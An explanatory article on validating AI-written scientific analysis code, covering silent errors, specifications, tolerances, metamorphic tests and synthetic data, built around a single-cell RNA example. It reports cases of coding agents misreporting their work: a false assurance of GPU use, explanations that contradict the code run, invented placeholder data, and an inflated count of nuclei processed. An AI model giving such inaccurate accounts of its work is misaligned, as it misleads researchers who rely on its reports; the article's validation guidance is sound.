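# Validating AI-written analysis code in research: synthetic data, comparison between implementations, and summary metrics

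## Why code that runs can still be wrong

Analysis code turns a study's raw measurements into estimates, tables and figures. Validating it means gathering evidence that it computes what the study needs. In the past, the person who validated the code had usually written it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made this less common. A researcher can now describe an analysis in a paragraph, receive several hundred lines of Python a minute later, and run them without reading them.

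A program can finish without an error message and still be wrong, so researchers need to test how AI-written code behaves. They can feed it synthetic data (artificial data whose right answer they chose themselves), compare its output with the output of other programs, or score that output with summary metrics. Each method catches some faults and misses others.

### Silent errors and the missing oracle

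A silent error is a fault that lets code finish normally and return a plausible but wrong result. It can do more harm than a crash, which might take an afternoon to fix. Nothing in the output distinguishes the wrong result from a correct one, so it can end up in a published table.

Scientific programmers knew about this problem long before language models wrote code. In *Testing Scientific Software*, Kanewala and Bieman (2018) reviewed 62 studies from before 2013 and found that off-by-one faults had made seismic programs less precise, and that several geoscience packages gave reasonable-looking results that disagreed with one another. Some scientists had begun revising their physics when the problem was a small coding fault, and others had to retract papers. AI agents (language models that write code, run it and act on the results) also produce a fluent explanation of what they did, which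 may not match the code. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives an example in which trial accounts are excluded according to the explanation but included in the query that ran.

To catch a silent error, someone has to know what the output should have been. Software testers call the source of the right answer a test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains the idea with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly returns "false" for 1900, but only someone who knows the rule about century years, which is the oracle here, can tell that this is correct.

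Research code often has nothing like the calendar rule to check its output against. A laboratory runs a script to estimate a treatment effect because it doesn't know the effect and usually has no other reliable way to find it. Sometimes the data and the method fully determine the right output, but nobody is going to work it out by hand for a table with millions of entries. Checking whether the result is plausible doesn't help much either, because an effect of 0.3 looks as plausible as one of 0.4, and often as plausible as one of −0.3.

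An oracle is a means of checking whether a program's output is correct. The best oracle is ground truth, a correct answer that is known because someone built it into the data or established it independently. Weaker oracles include a trusted older program, a hand calculation on ten rows, or a property that every correct answer must have, such as percentages that sum to 100. Much of the work of validating code that no one has read is finding or building an oracle when the real data don't include one.

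### Three questions that are easy to run together

Does the code run? The computer answers this for free, which probably explains why so many people stop there.

Code can run without meeting its specification, the written statement of what the analysis must compute, including its assumptions and edge cases. In The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, a neuroscientist describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rewrite a standard brain-imaging tool to use his Mac's graphics processor. He soon had a working program and Claude's assurance that it used the graphics processor, but quick testing showed that it did not and that it ran substantially slower than the original. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, has a category for such faults, summed up as "correct intent, wrong code". Its examples include joining the right tables on the wrong key and sorting the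 right column in the wrong direction.

Testing cannot establish whether the specified analysis is right for the research question, because a program can correctly implement a bad plan. In simulation work, checking code against its model is called verification, and checking the model against the world is called validation. Elsewhere, people use "validation" loosely for both.

When a specification leaves something out, the code still has to make a choice, and it can be hard to say whether a wrong choice is a coding fault or a bad plan. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on data about the chemical marks that regulate genes, traced many failures to such choices: a wrong statistic, a misapplied threshold, a wrong unit, or the wrong layer of the data file. Many of these choices would fit a generic workflow but were wrong for the particular assay, and a reader who did not know the assay would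 have seen nothing odd in the code.

### A running example with five faults

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how a drug changes human blood cells. It uses single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA copies of each gene in each cell to measure how active the gene is. The result is a table with one row per cell and one column per gene.

The study has four blood samples of 2,000 cells each, so the table has 8,000 rows. Each of two hospital sites supplied one sample from a treated donor and one from an untreated donor. The cells are T cells, B cells and monocytes. A second table, the metadata, records the sample, site, treatment and cell type of every cell.

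The measurements also have batch effects, which are differences between groups of measurements caused by how, where or when someone made them. There are batch effects between sites, because one site's instrument may capture more RNA per cell than the other's, and between samples within a site, because one tube may have stood on the bench an hour longer than another.

A language model writes a script that must produce an embedding and a set of treatment effects. The embedding is a table that gives each cell a position in a space of few dimensions, so that similar cells lie close together. In a good embedding of these data, the script has removed the batch effects, so the monocytes from all four samples lie close together. The script must also estimate a treatment effect, with a standard error, for every gene in every cell type. It reports each effect as a difference in base-2 logarithms, so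 1 means the drug doubled the gene's activity.

Because each sample is either wholly treated or wholly untreated, a script that removed every difference between samples would also remove the drug's effect. The script should therefore use the corrected embedding only to group and display cells, and estimate the treatment effect from the original counts, adjusting for site.

Here are five ways for such a script to go wrong without crashing.

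1. It drops the batch adjustment. The script calls a correction function, which returns a new table, and then carries on with the old one. The log still reads "batch correction complete". In the embedding, the cells now separate by site. If the site adjustment is missing from the treatment model too, the estimated effect hardly moves, because each site has one treated and one untreated sample and the site difference cancels. Anybody who checks only the headline number will miss the fault.

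2. The metadata rows are out of order with the data. The script matches the tables by position instead of by cell identifier. Say one file lists the samples in the order of sequencing and the other lists them alphabetically. The samples are equal in size, so the blocks of 2,000 rows line up exactly and every sample takes another one's labels. If the treated and untreated samples trade places at both sites, the drug's effect can come out with its sign reversed.

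3. The script treats cells as independent replicates. The study has two treated donors and two untreated ones, but the script counts thousands of cells per group and reports a tiny standard error. Cells from one donor resemble each other. Let m be the number of cells per sample and ρ the share of the total variance that lies between samples within a treatment group. Counting cells as independent then understates the variance of a sample's mean by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 500 monocytes per sample and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 6, and the standard error is about 2.4 times too small. The estimated effect itself is fine.

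4. A default is wrong. The specification asks for base-2 logarithms, and the logarithm function in Python and R uses base e unless the caller asks for something else. A doubling then appears as 0.69 instead of 1. Every gene's effect shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of genes and the shape of every plot stay as they were.

5. Random numbers stand in for missing input. The file for one sample fails to load, and a fallback branch, perhaps left over from a trial run, draws random counts of the right shape. A quarter of the cells are now fiction. Agents do produce invented data: in *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of long biological analyses, synthetic or placeholder output made up 20% of the failures assigned to the model Grok 4.3, though at most 7% for any other system.

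### How often current agents err silently

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted silent errors across 1,054 data-analysis tasks from three public benchmarks. They tested DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plan and results as it works, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They reviewed the 580 runs that scored zero and found that 405 (69.8%) had delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting any failure. Only 84 runs delivered nothing. Of the tasks for which DS-STAR delivered a substantive result, 41.8% had a silent error.

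In one of their examples, a simple task asks for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merges the two tables without specifying which rows belong together, so the software pairs each row in one table with every row in the other. The result is a well-formed table with 25 rows instead of five.

Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that tries to stop such errors while the agent works. It records each operation together with what the agent has observed about the data, and blocks some operations that conflict with those observations. For instance, if a complete listing of a column shows only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States". On the same tasks, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. Wrong transformations, such as the 25-row merge, fell from 12.4% of delivered tasks to 3.7%. Errors of scope or selection, where the agent analysed the wrong part of the data,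 fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can detect an operation that conflicts with a table much more easily than one that answers a different question from the one the user asked.

These numbers have limitations. The audit covers only runs that scored zero, so it leaves out mistakes in partly correct answers. The authors were also grading a competitor of their own system. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is not among the strongest models, but that may matter less than expected, because switching DS-STAR to GPT-5.6 Luna raised its score only from 0.484 to 0.530 on one of the three benchmarks.

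*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) reports a smaller, tidier experiment that supports the same conclusion. Necula had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs for 30 questions about European statistics, three times under each of four conditions, and compared the answers with frozen official data. When the model was given only the task, 64.8% of the programs that ran returned a wrong answer. Adding a card that explained the dataset's codes and units reduced this to 33.3%, mostly because the model stopped choosing the wrong filters.

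Necula then allowed up to three attempts whenever a program failed to run or produced badly formed output. In one condition the model was given the diagnostics; in another it was given only the original request again. Both conditions ended with 76.7% of answers correct, and with silent errors in 23.3% and 20.7% of the programs that ran. The error messages therefore gave no benefit beyond that of the extra attempts. This makes sense because a program with a silent error doesn't stop, so there is no error message to help the model correct it.

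The tasks closest to the running example come from *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026), which contains ten biological analyses, including a single-cell study of muscle before and after exercise. A separate language model judged how many of the required steps each agent completed. Among the best agents, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps and GPT-5.2 completed 92.5%.

Fa and colleagues then tampered with GPT-5.2's inputs and inspected by hand what it did. When they corrupted input files, the agent noticed in seven of ten tasks but did not always stop. In three of those seven, it flagged the problem and worked around it with other analyses or downloaded references, and in a fourth it carried on until a later tool failed. When they scrambled the metadata in a task about the genetics of cystic fibrosis, much as in the running example, the agent noticed nothing and produced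 incorrect results. They also added decoy files, which the agent used in two of ten tasks, in one case because it had loaded every file with a certain ending. Padding the prompt with 800 to 1,900 words of irrelevant background cut the number of completed steps by 28%, but mostly because the agent gave up, which the user can see.

They also repeated nine of the unaltered tasks four times each. On average, two runs of the same task shared 43% of the genes, pathways, species and other items that either run reported. For the single-cell study, the figure was 11%. Some of the tasks allowed several defensible answers, but when a task allows only one, at most one of two conflicting results can be right.

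These tests used one trial per task and condition, and GPT-5.2 is no longer a current model, so the exact counts deserve little weight. The problem persists in later models, however. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of microscope image analysis, documents a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had processed all 27 images and measured 1,609 cell nuclei, but the table it delivered contained only 266, compared with 2,062 in the reference analysis. The agent had apparently merged neighbouring nuclei. It also counted far more bright spots for a mutant than for the normal protein, whereas in the reference analysis the normal protein had the highest count. The agent had drawn 27 overlay images that would have shown the merging, but it never looked at them.

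### How researchers check AI-written code

In an early study of human checking, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), 22 analysts at a large software company judged answers produced by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Of the 52 sessions, 39 involved a faulty analysis. The analysts usually began with the procedure, reading the explanation or the code, and many turned to the data only after something seemed wrong. They noticed a possible problem in 34 sessions, so they missed at least five faulty analyses, even though they knew that errors were possible and had just seen one in a tutorial.

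In one of their cases, the question was how many products customers had returned, but the AI counted units instead of distinct products. An analyst checked the result with circular reasoning, forming an expectation from the AI's own explanation and code and then declaring the result correct because it matched.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) is a larger source on what researchers do with their own code. It analyses 527 written accounts from a survey in July and August 2025, almost all from people at American universities. Each respondent described one recent task and how they had decided that the AI's output was acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues could classify 506 of the accounts, and many mentioned more than one check.

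| Check the respondent reported | Accounts | Share of 506 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Own knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 45 | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a benchmark result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 14 | 2.8% |
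| Asking the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
| Review by a colleague | 10 | 2.0% |
| Checking the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Asking a second AI tool | 2 | 0.4% |

More experienced programmers did not report different checks from less experienced ones. Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to which checks they reported or how many, but it did correlate with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). A researcher's confidence in having checked the code is therefore poor evidence that they checked it well.

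The percentages probably understate how much checking people did, since people forget steps or leave them out, and someone who wrote "I ran it" may well have looked at the numbers too. The survey also predates the wide use of agents that run and test their own code. A light check is sometimes enough. For example, someone who asked for blue bars instead of red can see at a glance whether the bars are blue. Errors in data handling are harder to see, because a table with misaligned rows looks like any other table. In 26 of the 121 accounts of data handling, people reported only running the code.

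O'Brien and colleagues suggest that whether a check is formal matters less than whether it brings in anything from outside the exchange between the researcher and the AI. Running the code, looking over the result and asking the same AI for an explanation add nothing from outside. Documentation, a benchmark result, a colleague, a hand calculation or a second AI tool comes at least partly from outside, but at most 101 of the 506 accounts, or one in five, mentioned any of these. Some respondents devised their own oracle. One made two small mock data files "for which the answer was easily determined" and ran the code on those.

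## Fixing the specification and the acceptance criteria first

The correct answer for a small mock file is easy to work out only if the request specifies what the code should compute, and many requests don't. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for one American stock fund and asked, among other questions, how trading volume had changed. The agents that measured volume in dollars found a median rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a median fall of 4.6%. Both answers can be correct, since a rising share price raises the dollar figure.

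Someone who compared one program from each group would see opposite signs and look for a bug, even though both programs could be correct. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points across all the agents, but at most 0.25 points among agents that had made the same choice between dollars and shares. So the choices have to be in the specification before anyone can treat a disagreement between two programs as evidence of a bug.

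Agreement can also mislead. Gao and Xiao put the same question to 35 agents from OpenAI's Codex, and 34 of them counted shares. The spread shrank to 1.7 points, although the question was as ambiguous as before. An ambiguous request can also cause separately written programs to have the same fault. Specifying one choice is often not enough. On a question about market efficiency, the most influential choice explained only 17% of the variance, and agents that made the same choice disagreed about as much as the whole group did.

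### Where run-to-run differences come from

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured how much AI-written analyses vary when the request stays the same. Their data were 3,718 public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. Each script had to merge twelve yearly files, mark reappointments, compute a reappointment rate for each department and year, regress that rate on the number of appointments, and draw a plot. Cui and Alexander combined six models, two ways of prompting and four settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words. They ran each of the 48 resulting configurations ten times.

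The output files nearly always had the right columns and data types, but the values were less reliable. They differed most from a human analyst's in the two steps that marked and aggregated reappointments. Some scripts left out a file or parsed the years differently. Some ordered tied records differently when sorting, which changed which record counted as a person's first appointment. Others differed in how they handled the 1.5% of records with no organisation. The regression slopes fell into clusters and varied in sign as well as size. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few would have supported a claim that there was one. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

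Most of these differences are hard to call bugs. The rule in the prompt was to mark a record as a reappointment if the same name, position and organisation had appeared before. It left unspecified whether a first appearance should keep a mark the government had already given it, and a careful programmer could either keep or remove the mark.

The models in that experiment wrote their code in one go. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, let agents run and revise theirs, and the results still varied. In twenty runs each, Claude Code and Codex tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Of Codex's 359 estimates, 23.4% were significantly negative, 15.8% were significantly positive, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Fifteen recorded choices about measures, samples and models explained 22% of the variance within a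 Codex run, but only about 1% within a Claude Code run. A specification that covers only the well-known choices may therefore fail to remove most of the variation.

In a second experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients. Both agents matched every one when given the original code, but when given only a description of the methods, they matched all the reported figures for a coefficient about 1% of the time or less. The researchers traced the persistent mismatches mainly to four choices that neither the article nor its supplement mentioned. One was how to treat people whose income field held 999,996, the survey's code for "no answer". The agents' decisions on such points changed the number of respondents in the analysis by up to about 1,000.

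Analyses can differ because of mistakes or because of defensible choices, and it helps to count the two separately. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) first fixed the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. Otherwise one analyst may report an odds ratio and another a difference in risk, and the numbers will differ even if both are right. They then had a separate model audit almost 5,000 runs for faults such as invented results. Under a neutral prompt it rejected 23% of them. The runs that passed still disagreed, in one dataset even about the direction of the effect. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents one human team's documented specification, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

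### What a precise request fixes, and what it doesn't

In an example from particle physics, Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, write their requests as task cards, which are itemised lists of selection rules, plots and outputs. One card, for an analysis of top quarks, included a request for a plot of the reconstructed top quark's mass, with an axis from 100 to 250 GeV (a unit that physicists use for mass).

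Qwen3-14B, a small open model, wrote ten scripts from this card, and all ten ran at the first attempt. Nine kept 1,205 collision events because they treated the plot's range as a rule for discarding events, which the card never asked for. The tenth avoided this mistake and kept 1,777, but a different error left its plot empty. A larger model with 32 billion parameters also used the plot's range to discard events in all ten runs.

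The card also required the distance between a lepton and the *closest* b jet (a spray of particles from a bottom quark). In eight of ten runs, both models instead used the *leading* b jet, the one with the most momentum. This was an error, although the card did not specify which jets were candidates.

Hammad and Nojiri rewrote the card to define the closest jet before using it and to make the mass range an explicit selection rule. The larger model then made neither mistake in ten runs. Part of that improvement is true by definition, because the old scripts had applied a cut that the card didn't specify, and the new card requires it. The smaller model also made neither mistake, but it now used the wrong muon threshold in all ten runs.

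They also had a model search the cards for ambiguities before anyone wrote code. It raised 208 points, of which 47 were unresolved choices and 143 were already settled in the card. That is a poor hit rate, but each search returned at most three points, so a person can sort them in a minute or two.

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a clinical study from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, directly compares work with and without a prewritten plan. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data behind a published analysis of treatment for an eye disease. In nine runs, Claude received only the clinical aims and drafted its own analysis plan. In nine others, it received a plan written by the investigators.

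The published analysis of the first outcome used 5,978 eyes. Without the investigators' plan, seven of the nine runs used 5,794. The researchers traced the missing 184 eyes to a strict inequality, which leaves out cases exactly on a boundary. With the plan, seven of the eight runs that finished used 5,978.

The main problem was then that the scripts included the number of injections in the statistical model, although the plan said to leave it out and explained why. In half of the finished runs, the main hazard ratio (how much faster one group reaches an outcome than another) came out 12% to 15% too low. The researchers suggest that language models are more reliable at including what a plan describes than at leaving out what it excludes. Each exclusion therefore needs its own check, ideally against the formula in the code. A good plan from Claude itself did not guarantee good code either,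 as two of the best plans came with some of the worst code.

The scripts also inherited a weakness from the published analysis, which had treated eyes from one patient as independent. The blood-cell script may treat cells from one donor the same way.

### A specification for the running example

A usable specification for the blood-cell study fits on a page. The thresholds below are examples, and another laboratory could defend different ones.

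| Item | What the specification says |
|---|---|
| Estimand | For each gene in each cell type, the difference in base-2 log activity between treated and untreated donors, averaged over the two sites. A positive value means more activity with the drug. |
| Unit of analysis | The blood sample. There are four, whatever the number of cells. |
| Exclusions | Keep all 8,000 cells. Within a cell type, report a gene only if at least two samples have 10 or more counts of it. Exactly 10 is enough. |
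| Order of steps | (1) Match metadata to counts by cell identifier. (2) Add up the original counts for each gene, cell type and sample. (3) Convert them to counts per million within that cell type and sample. (4) Add 1 and take the base-2 logarithm. (5) Subtract untreated from treated within each site, then average the two differences. |
| Embedding | Correct for site and sample. Use the result to group and display cells, never in the five steps above. |
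| Defaults | State the version of every package, the number of dimensions, the random seed and the base of every logarithm. |
| Edge cases | Stop with an error if a file is missing, an identifier appears twice, or a cell has no match. Never substitute data. If any sample has fewer than 20 cells of a type, return "missing" for that type, not zero. |

The order of the steps can change the result. For example, if two cells have 0 and 6 counts of a gene, averaging the counts gives 3, and then adding 1 and taking the base-2 logarithm gives 2. Adding 1 and taking the logarithm for each cell before averaging gives 1.4.

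The specification should record default settings because they differ between packages. *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* compares Seurat and Scanpy, the two standard tools for such data, and finds considerable differences when both run with default settings. Different versions of the same package also gave different lists of significant genes.

The standard error follows from the unit of analysis. Call the treated-minus-untreated differences at the two sites d₁ and d₂. Then

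effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2  and  standard error = |d₁ − d₂| / 2,

with one degree of freedom. If the differences are 0.9 and 1.1, the effect is 1.0 and the standard error 0.1. That looks impressive until one computes the 95% interval. With one degree of freedom the multiplier is 12.7, so the interval runs from −0.27 to 2.27. Methods that pool information about variance across genes can do better, and a laboratory that wants one should name it in the specification. Either way, it is better to discover how little four samples can establish before the script has produced a table of tiny p-values.

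To check whether its page is complete, the laboratory can give it, with little else, to a second model and see whether that model's code reaches the same result. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested written plans this way in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*. On 239 realistic tasks, the second model reproduced the result for 55% to 72% of the plans by o3-mini, the best of their models, and for 67% of the plans by human experts. Those models are old now, but the test still makes sense. A mismatch often means that a line on the page needs to be more precise. Because both models can be wrong in the same way, as Zeng and colleagues warn, a match is weaker evidence.

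### Four kinds of acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion sets how closely the output must match the oracle's answer, and the same runs can fail almost completely under one criterion and do fairly well under another. In a study by Alizadeh and colleagues, agents working from the methods description alone almost never reproduced a coefficient exactly, but they got its sign and significance right 69% of the time (Claude Code) and 78% of the time (Codex).

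*Exact equality* suits anything that a program counts or copies, such as the number of cells per sample, the identifiers, or the list of variables in a model. Checking it takes little effort and catches many errors. One script in the clinical study cut the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows, where the reference analysis had 35,949. Its concordance, a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk, rose from 0.749 to 0.867, so anyone looking only at that score would have thought the model had improved.

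*Numerical tolerance* suits calculations with decimals. Computers usually keep about 16 significant digits, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last few. The usual test accepts a new value x against a reference value r if

|x − r| ≤ a + b|r|,

where a is the absolute tolerance and b the relative tolerance.

*Statistical agreement* is for outputs that depend on random draws. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles estimates a p-value near 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.007, so two correct runs can easily differ by 0.01 but will rarely differ by more than 0.02. Differences should be compared with the random error of the computation, not the standard error of the study, because two programs that read the same four blood samples share the same sampling error. If one reports an effect of 1.0 and the other 1.3, a study standard error of 0.4 does not explain the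 difference. The criterion should also specify how many failures to allow, since over 10,000 genes, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 500 even when both programs are right.

The fourth kind, a *metamorphic relation*, specifies whether and how the output must change when the tester changes the input. The tester can check it without knowing the correct output.

### Choosing tolerances before seeing results

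The formula combines a relative and an absolute tolerance because neither works alone. A relative tolerance is too strict near zero, where 0.000003 is three times 0.000001 but the difference doesn't matter biologically. An absolute tolerance that suits large values can hide a serious error in small ones.

To set a tolerance, the tester first estimates how large a meaningless difference can be. Rerunning a trusted calculation with the rows in another order helps estimate this, as does checking the rounding in a published table, where a value printed to three decimals can be off by up to 0.0005. The tester then identifies the smallest difference that would matter, either because it would change a conclusion or because a plausible fault would cause it. The tolerance should fall between these two values, closer to the first.

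In the running example, two programs that follow the specification on the same counts should agree to about ten digits, so setting both a and b to 0.000001 leaves ample margin. Using natural logarithms by mistake shrinks every effect by 31%. If a were 0.01 instead, the test would still catch this mistake for a gene whose true effect is 1, but it would miss it for any gene whose true effect is below about 0.03, because the error would be smaller than 0.01. A test on only ten genes that barely respond to the drug could therefore pass even though the program used the wrong logarithm.

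The clinical study shows how much the choice of tolerance can matter. Its reference hazard ratio was 1.434. Of the eight runs that finished with the investigators' plan, four came within 0.3% of it and the other four fell between 1.219 and 1.264. A relative tolerance of 1% would accept only the first four, while 15% would accept all eight. Even a 1% tolerance would miss one error, because the unwanted injection count was also in scripts that produced the right hazard ratio. Only an exact check on the list of variables would have caught it in those scripts.

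Five of the runs without that plan computed the hazard ratio per letter on the eye chart, while the reference used steps of five letters. Their result of 1.075 therefore seems far off, although it is equivalent to 1.436 per five letters (1.075⁵). The specification has to state the unit, because no tolerance can resolve a mismatch in units.

Choosing the acceptance criterion after seeing the results can let an unsupported conclusion pass, much as altering a test can let wrong output pass. In one condition, Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. With the instruction, 12 of its 20 plans had no rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. Without it, nine plans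 had no rule, and only two of those runs ended in support.

Gao and Xiao guard against this in their system for re-examining published studies. One agent must name the statistical test in writing before any estimate exists, and a script checks that it has done so. A laboratory can get much the same protection by saving a dated file of tolerances before the first run.

### Relations that hold whatever the answer

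Metamorphic testing dates from 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). The tester runs the program on one input, transforms that input in a chosen way, runs the program again on the new input, and reports a failure if the two outputs don't have the expected relation. The same relation can serve as the oracle for any number of inputs, including the real data.

For the running example, one relation is that shuffling the rows of the count table and the metadata in the same random order must leave every treatment effect unchanged. This test exposes code that depends on row order, such as a script that assumes the first 2,000 rows are the first sample.

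Shuffling *only* the metadata catches misaligned metadata. A script that matches by cell identifier returns the same effects as before, while one that matches by position scatters the treatment labels over all four samples, and the drug's effects shrink towards zero. Shuffling the counts and metadata together misses this fault completely, because a row of counts that is already beside the wrong row of metadata moves with it and stays wrongly paired.

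A script that ignored its input and printed a fixed table would pass both versions. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* describes the same gap in tests of language models, which may repeat a memorised answer after the question has changed. The remedy is to add a test that changes the input in a way that must change the output.

*Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* describes a test for gene activity that duplicates the reads of a single gene. To adapt it to the blood cells, the tester doubles one gene's counts in every cell from a treated donor, finding those cells by identifier. The gene's effect should rise by about 1. The tester can calculate the tolerance from the specification. For a gene with 100 to 1,000 counts per million, the added 1 in step 4 and the slightly larger total in step 3 reduce the rise to between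 0.993 and 0.998, so a tolerance of ±0.01 is enough.

If the code uses natural logarithms, the effect rises by 0.69. If the labels of treated and untreated samples are swapped, it falls by 1. If random numbers have replaced one of the treated samples, the doubling does not affect that sample, and the effect rises by about 0.5. The check does not detect invented counts in an untreated sample.

Neither relation tests the embedding or the standard errors, so they cannot detect a dropped batch adjustment or cells counted as independent replicates.

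A relation can also be wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that people often guess relations, and *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard* notes that a violation may only mean that the program's design differs from what its users expect. For instance, doubling every count in the table can change the results, even though step 3 divides by the total. A gene with six counts in each sample would then have twelve, so it would pass the threshold of ten and appear in the output, as the specification requires.

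## Building synthetic data with a known answer

Doubling one gene's counts should raise its estimated effect by about 1, whatever the estimate was before. A script that ignores the batches can pass that test and still report the wrong effect. To check the effect itself, the tester needs data with a known true effect. A synthetic data generator is a program that produces such data from parameters the tester sets. The tester runs the unread script on this data and compares the estimated effect with the one they set.

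### From the estimand to the equations

The tester first decides which quantity the script should recover. For the blood cells, the specification defines it as the treated-minus-untreated difference in base-2 logarithms. The effect set in the generator can differ slightly from this quantity. Suppose the generator multiplies a gene's activity by 2^0.5, which is an effect of 0.5. Because the specification adds 1 before taking logarithms, a correct script returns 0.496 for a gene that starts at 100 counts per million and only 0.43 for one that starts at 5. A tester who expected 0.5 for both genes would wrongly suspect a bug. It is safer to calculate the expected answer by applying the specification to the noise-free counts.

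Then come the equations. For one gene in one cell, the expected count μ could follow

log₂ μ = a + τT + βB + u + log₂ L.

Here a is the gene's baseline activity and τ is the treatment effect, with T equal to 1 in treated cells and 0 in the others. The batch shift is β, with B equal to 1 in batch B and 0 in batch A. All cells in a sample share the deviation u. L is the cell's sequencing depth, meaning how much of its RNA the instrument picked up. The generator draws the count from a negative binomial distribution with mean μ and variance μ + φμ², where φ sets how far the variance exceeds the mean. *Splatter*, a popular simulator of single-cell data, builds on the same distribution.

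It helps to run the script once with all the random parts switched off. Any remaining error is then due to a fault in the script, the generator or the expected answer, rather than chance.

### A batch effect that looks like a drug effect

Everything in the equation except τ is nuisance structure, included to make a suspected fault visible. For example, a gene's activity, in base-2 logarithms, might average 2.0 in untreated cells from batch A, with the drug adding 0.5 and batch B adding 1.0. The dataset has 1,000 treated and 1,000 control cells, with 80% of the treated cells and 20% of the control cells in batch B.

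| | Batch A | Batch B | All cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 2.5 (200 cells) | 3.5 (800 cells) | 3.3 |
| Control | 2.0 (800 cells) | 3.0 (200 cells) | 2.2 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

A script that compares treated with control cells inside each batch returns 0.5. One that drops the batch adjustment returns 1.1, more than twice the true effect. In general, with a share p₁ of the treated cells and p₀ of the control cells in batch B, the unadjusted estimate is

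τ + β(p₁ − p₀) = 0.5 + 1.0 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.1.

If the drug had lowered the gene's activity by 0.5, the same fault would have given +0.1, with the wrong sign.

With a balanced design, p₁ equals p₀ and the second term vanishes, so the faulty script returns 0.5 and the fault is invisible. The obvious way to write a generator is to assign each cell to a batch at random, which produces a nearly balanced design. With 1,000 cells per group, the two shares typically differ by about 0.02. Copying the balanced layout of the blood-cell study also hides the fault, which matters because the laboratory may well reuse the script on a less balanced study.

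Two details can defeat the test even when 80% and 20% of the cells are in the right places. One concerns the unit of analysis. The specification for the blood-cell study gives each sample equal weight. Suppose the tester keeps four samples and makes them unequal in size to reach 80% and 20%. The two treated samples still average 3.0 and the two untreated ones 2.5, so a script that works on samples returns 0.5 with or without the adjustment. The imbalance has to be in the number of samples. With five treated samples, four of them in batch B, and five untreated samples, one of them in batch B, the unadjusted estimate is 1.1 again. (The specification then needs one more line, telling the script to average the samples of each group within a site before subtracting.)

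The batch shift must also differ between genes. If batch B captures twice as much RNA from *every* gene, normalising to counts per million removes the difference, and a script with no batch adjustment passes.

The same ten samples can expose all five faults from the running example. The values below ignore noise and the small effect of the added 1.

| Fault | What the tester builds in | Correct script | Faulty script |
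|---|---|---|---|
| Batch adjustment dropped | A gene-specific batch shift of 1.0 and unequal numbers of samples | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Metadata matched by position | Metadata rows in random order | 0.5 | About 0 |
| Cells counted as replicates | A deviation u for each sample | A standard error based on ten samples | A much smaller standard error |
| Natural logarithms | An effect other than zero | 0.5 | 0.35 |
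| Random numbers for missing input | One sample's file deleted | An error message | A complete table of results |

The parameters need to be chosen carefully because one fault can produce the same result as another or cancel it out. With a batch shift of −0.25, dropping the batch adjustment gives 0.35, the same as using natural logarithms. With a shift of 0.37, a script with both faults returns almost exactly the true value of 0.5 and passes. Giving each gene its own effect and batch shift prevents this, because the faults will not match or cancel for every gene.

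### Seeds and hidden answers

A seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws. Fixing the generator's seed makes it produce the same table each time, so a changed estimate points to a change in the script. The generator and the script should use different seeds, because two programs with the same seed can draw the same numbers, and the script's random choices would then be correlated with the noise in the data.

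One dataset is enough to detect a fault as large as the dropped adjustment. If individual cells vary with a standard deviation of 1 and samples don't differ otherwise, the adjusted estimate from the 2,000 cells has a standard error of 0.056. The difference between 1.1 and 0.5 is more than ten times that. Detecting small biases or wrong standard errors takes many simulated datasets.

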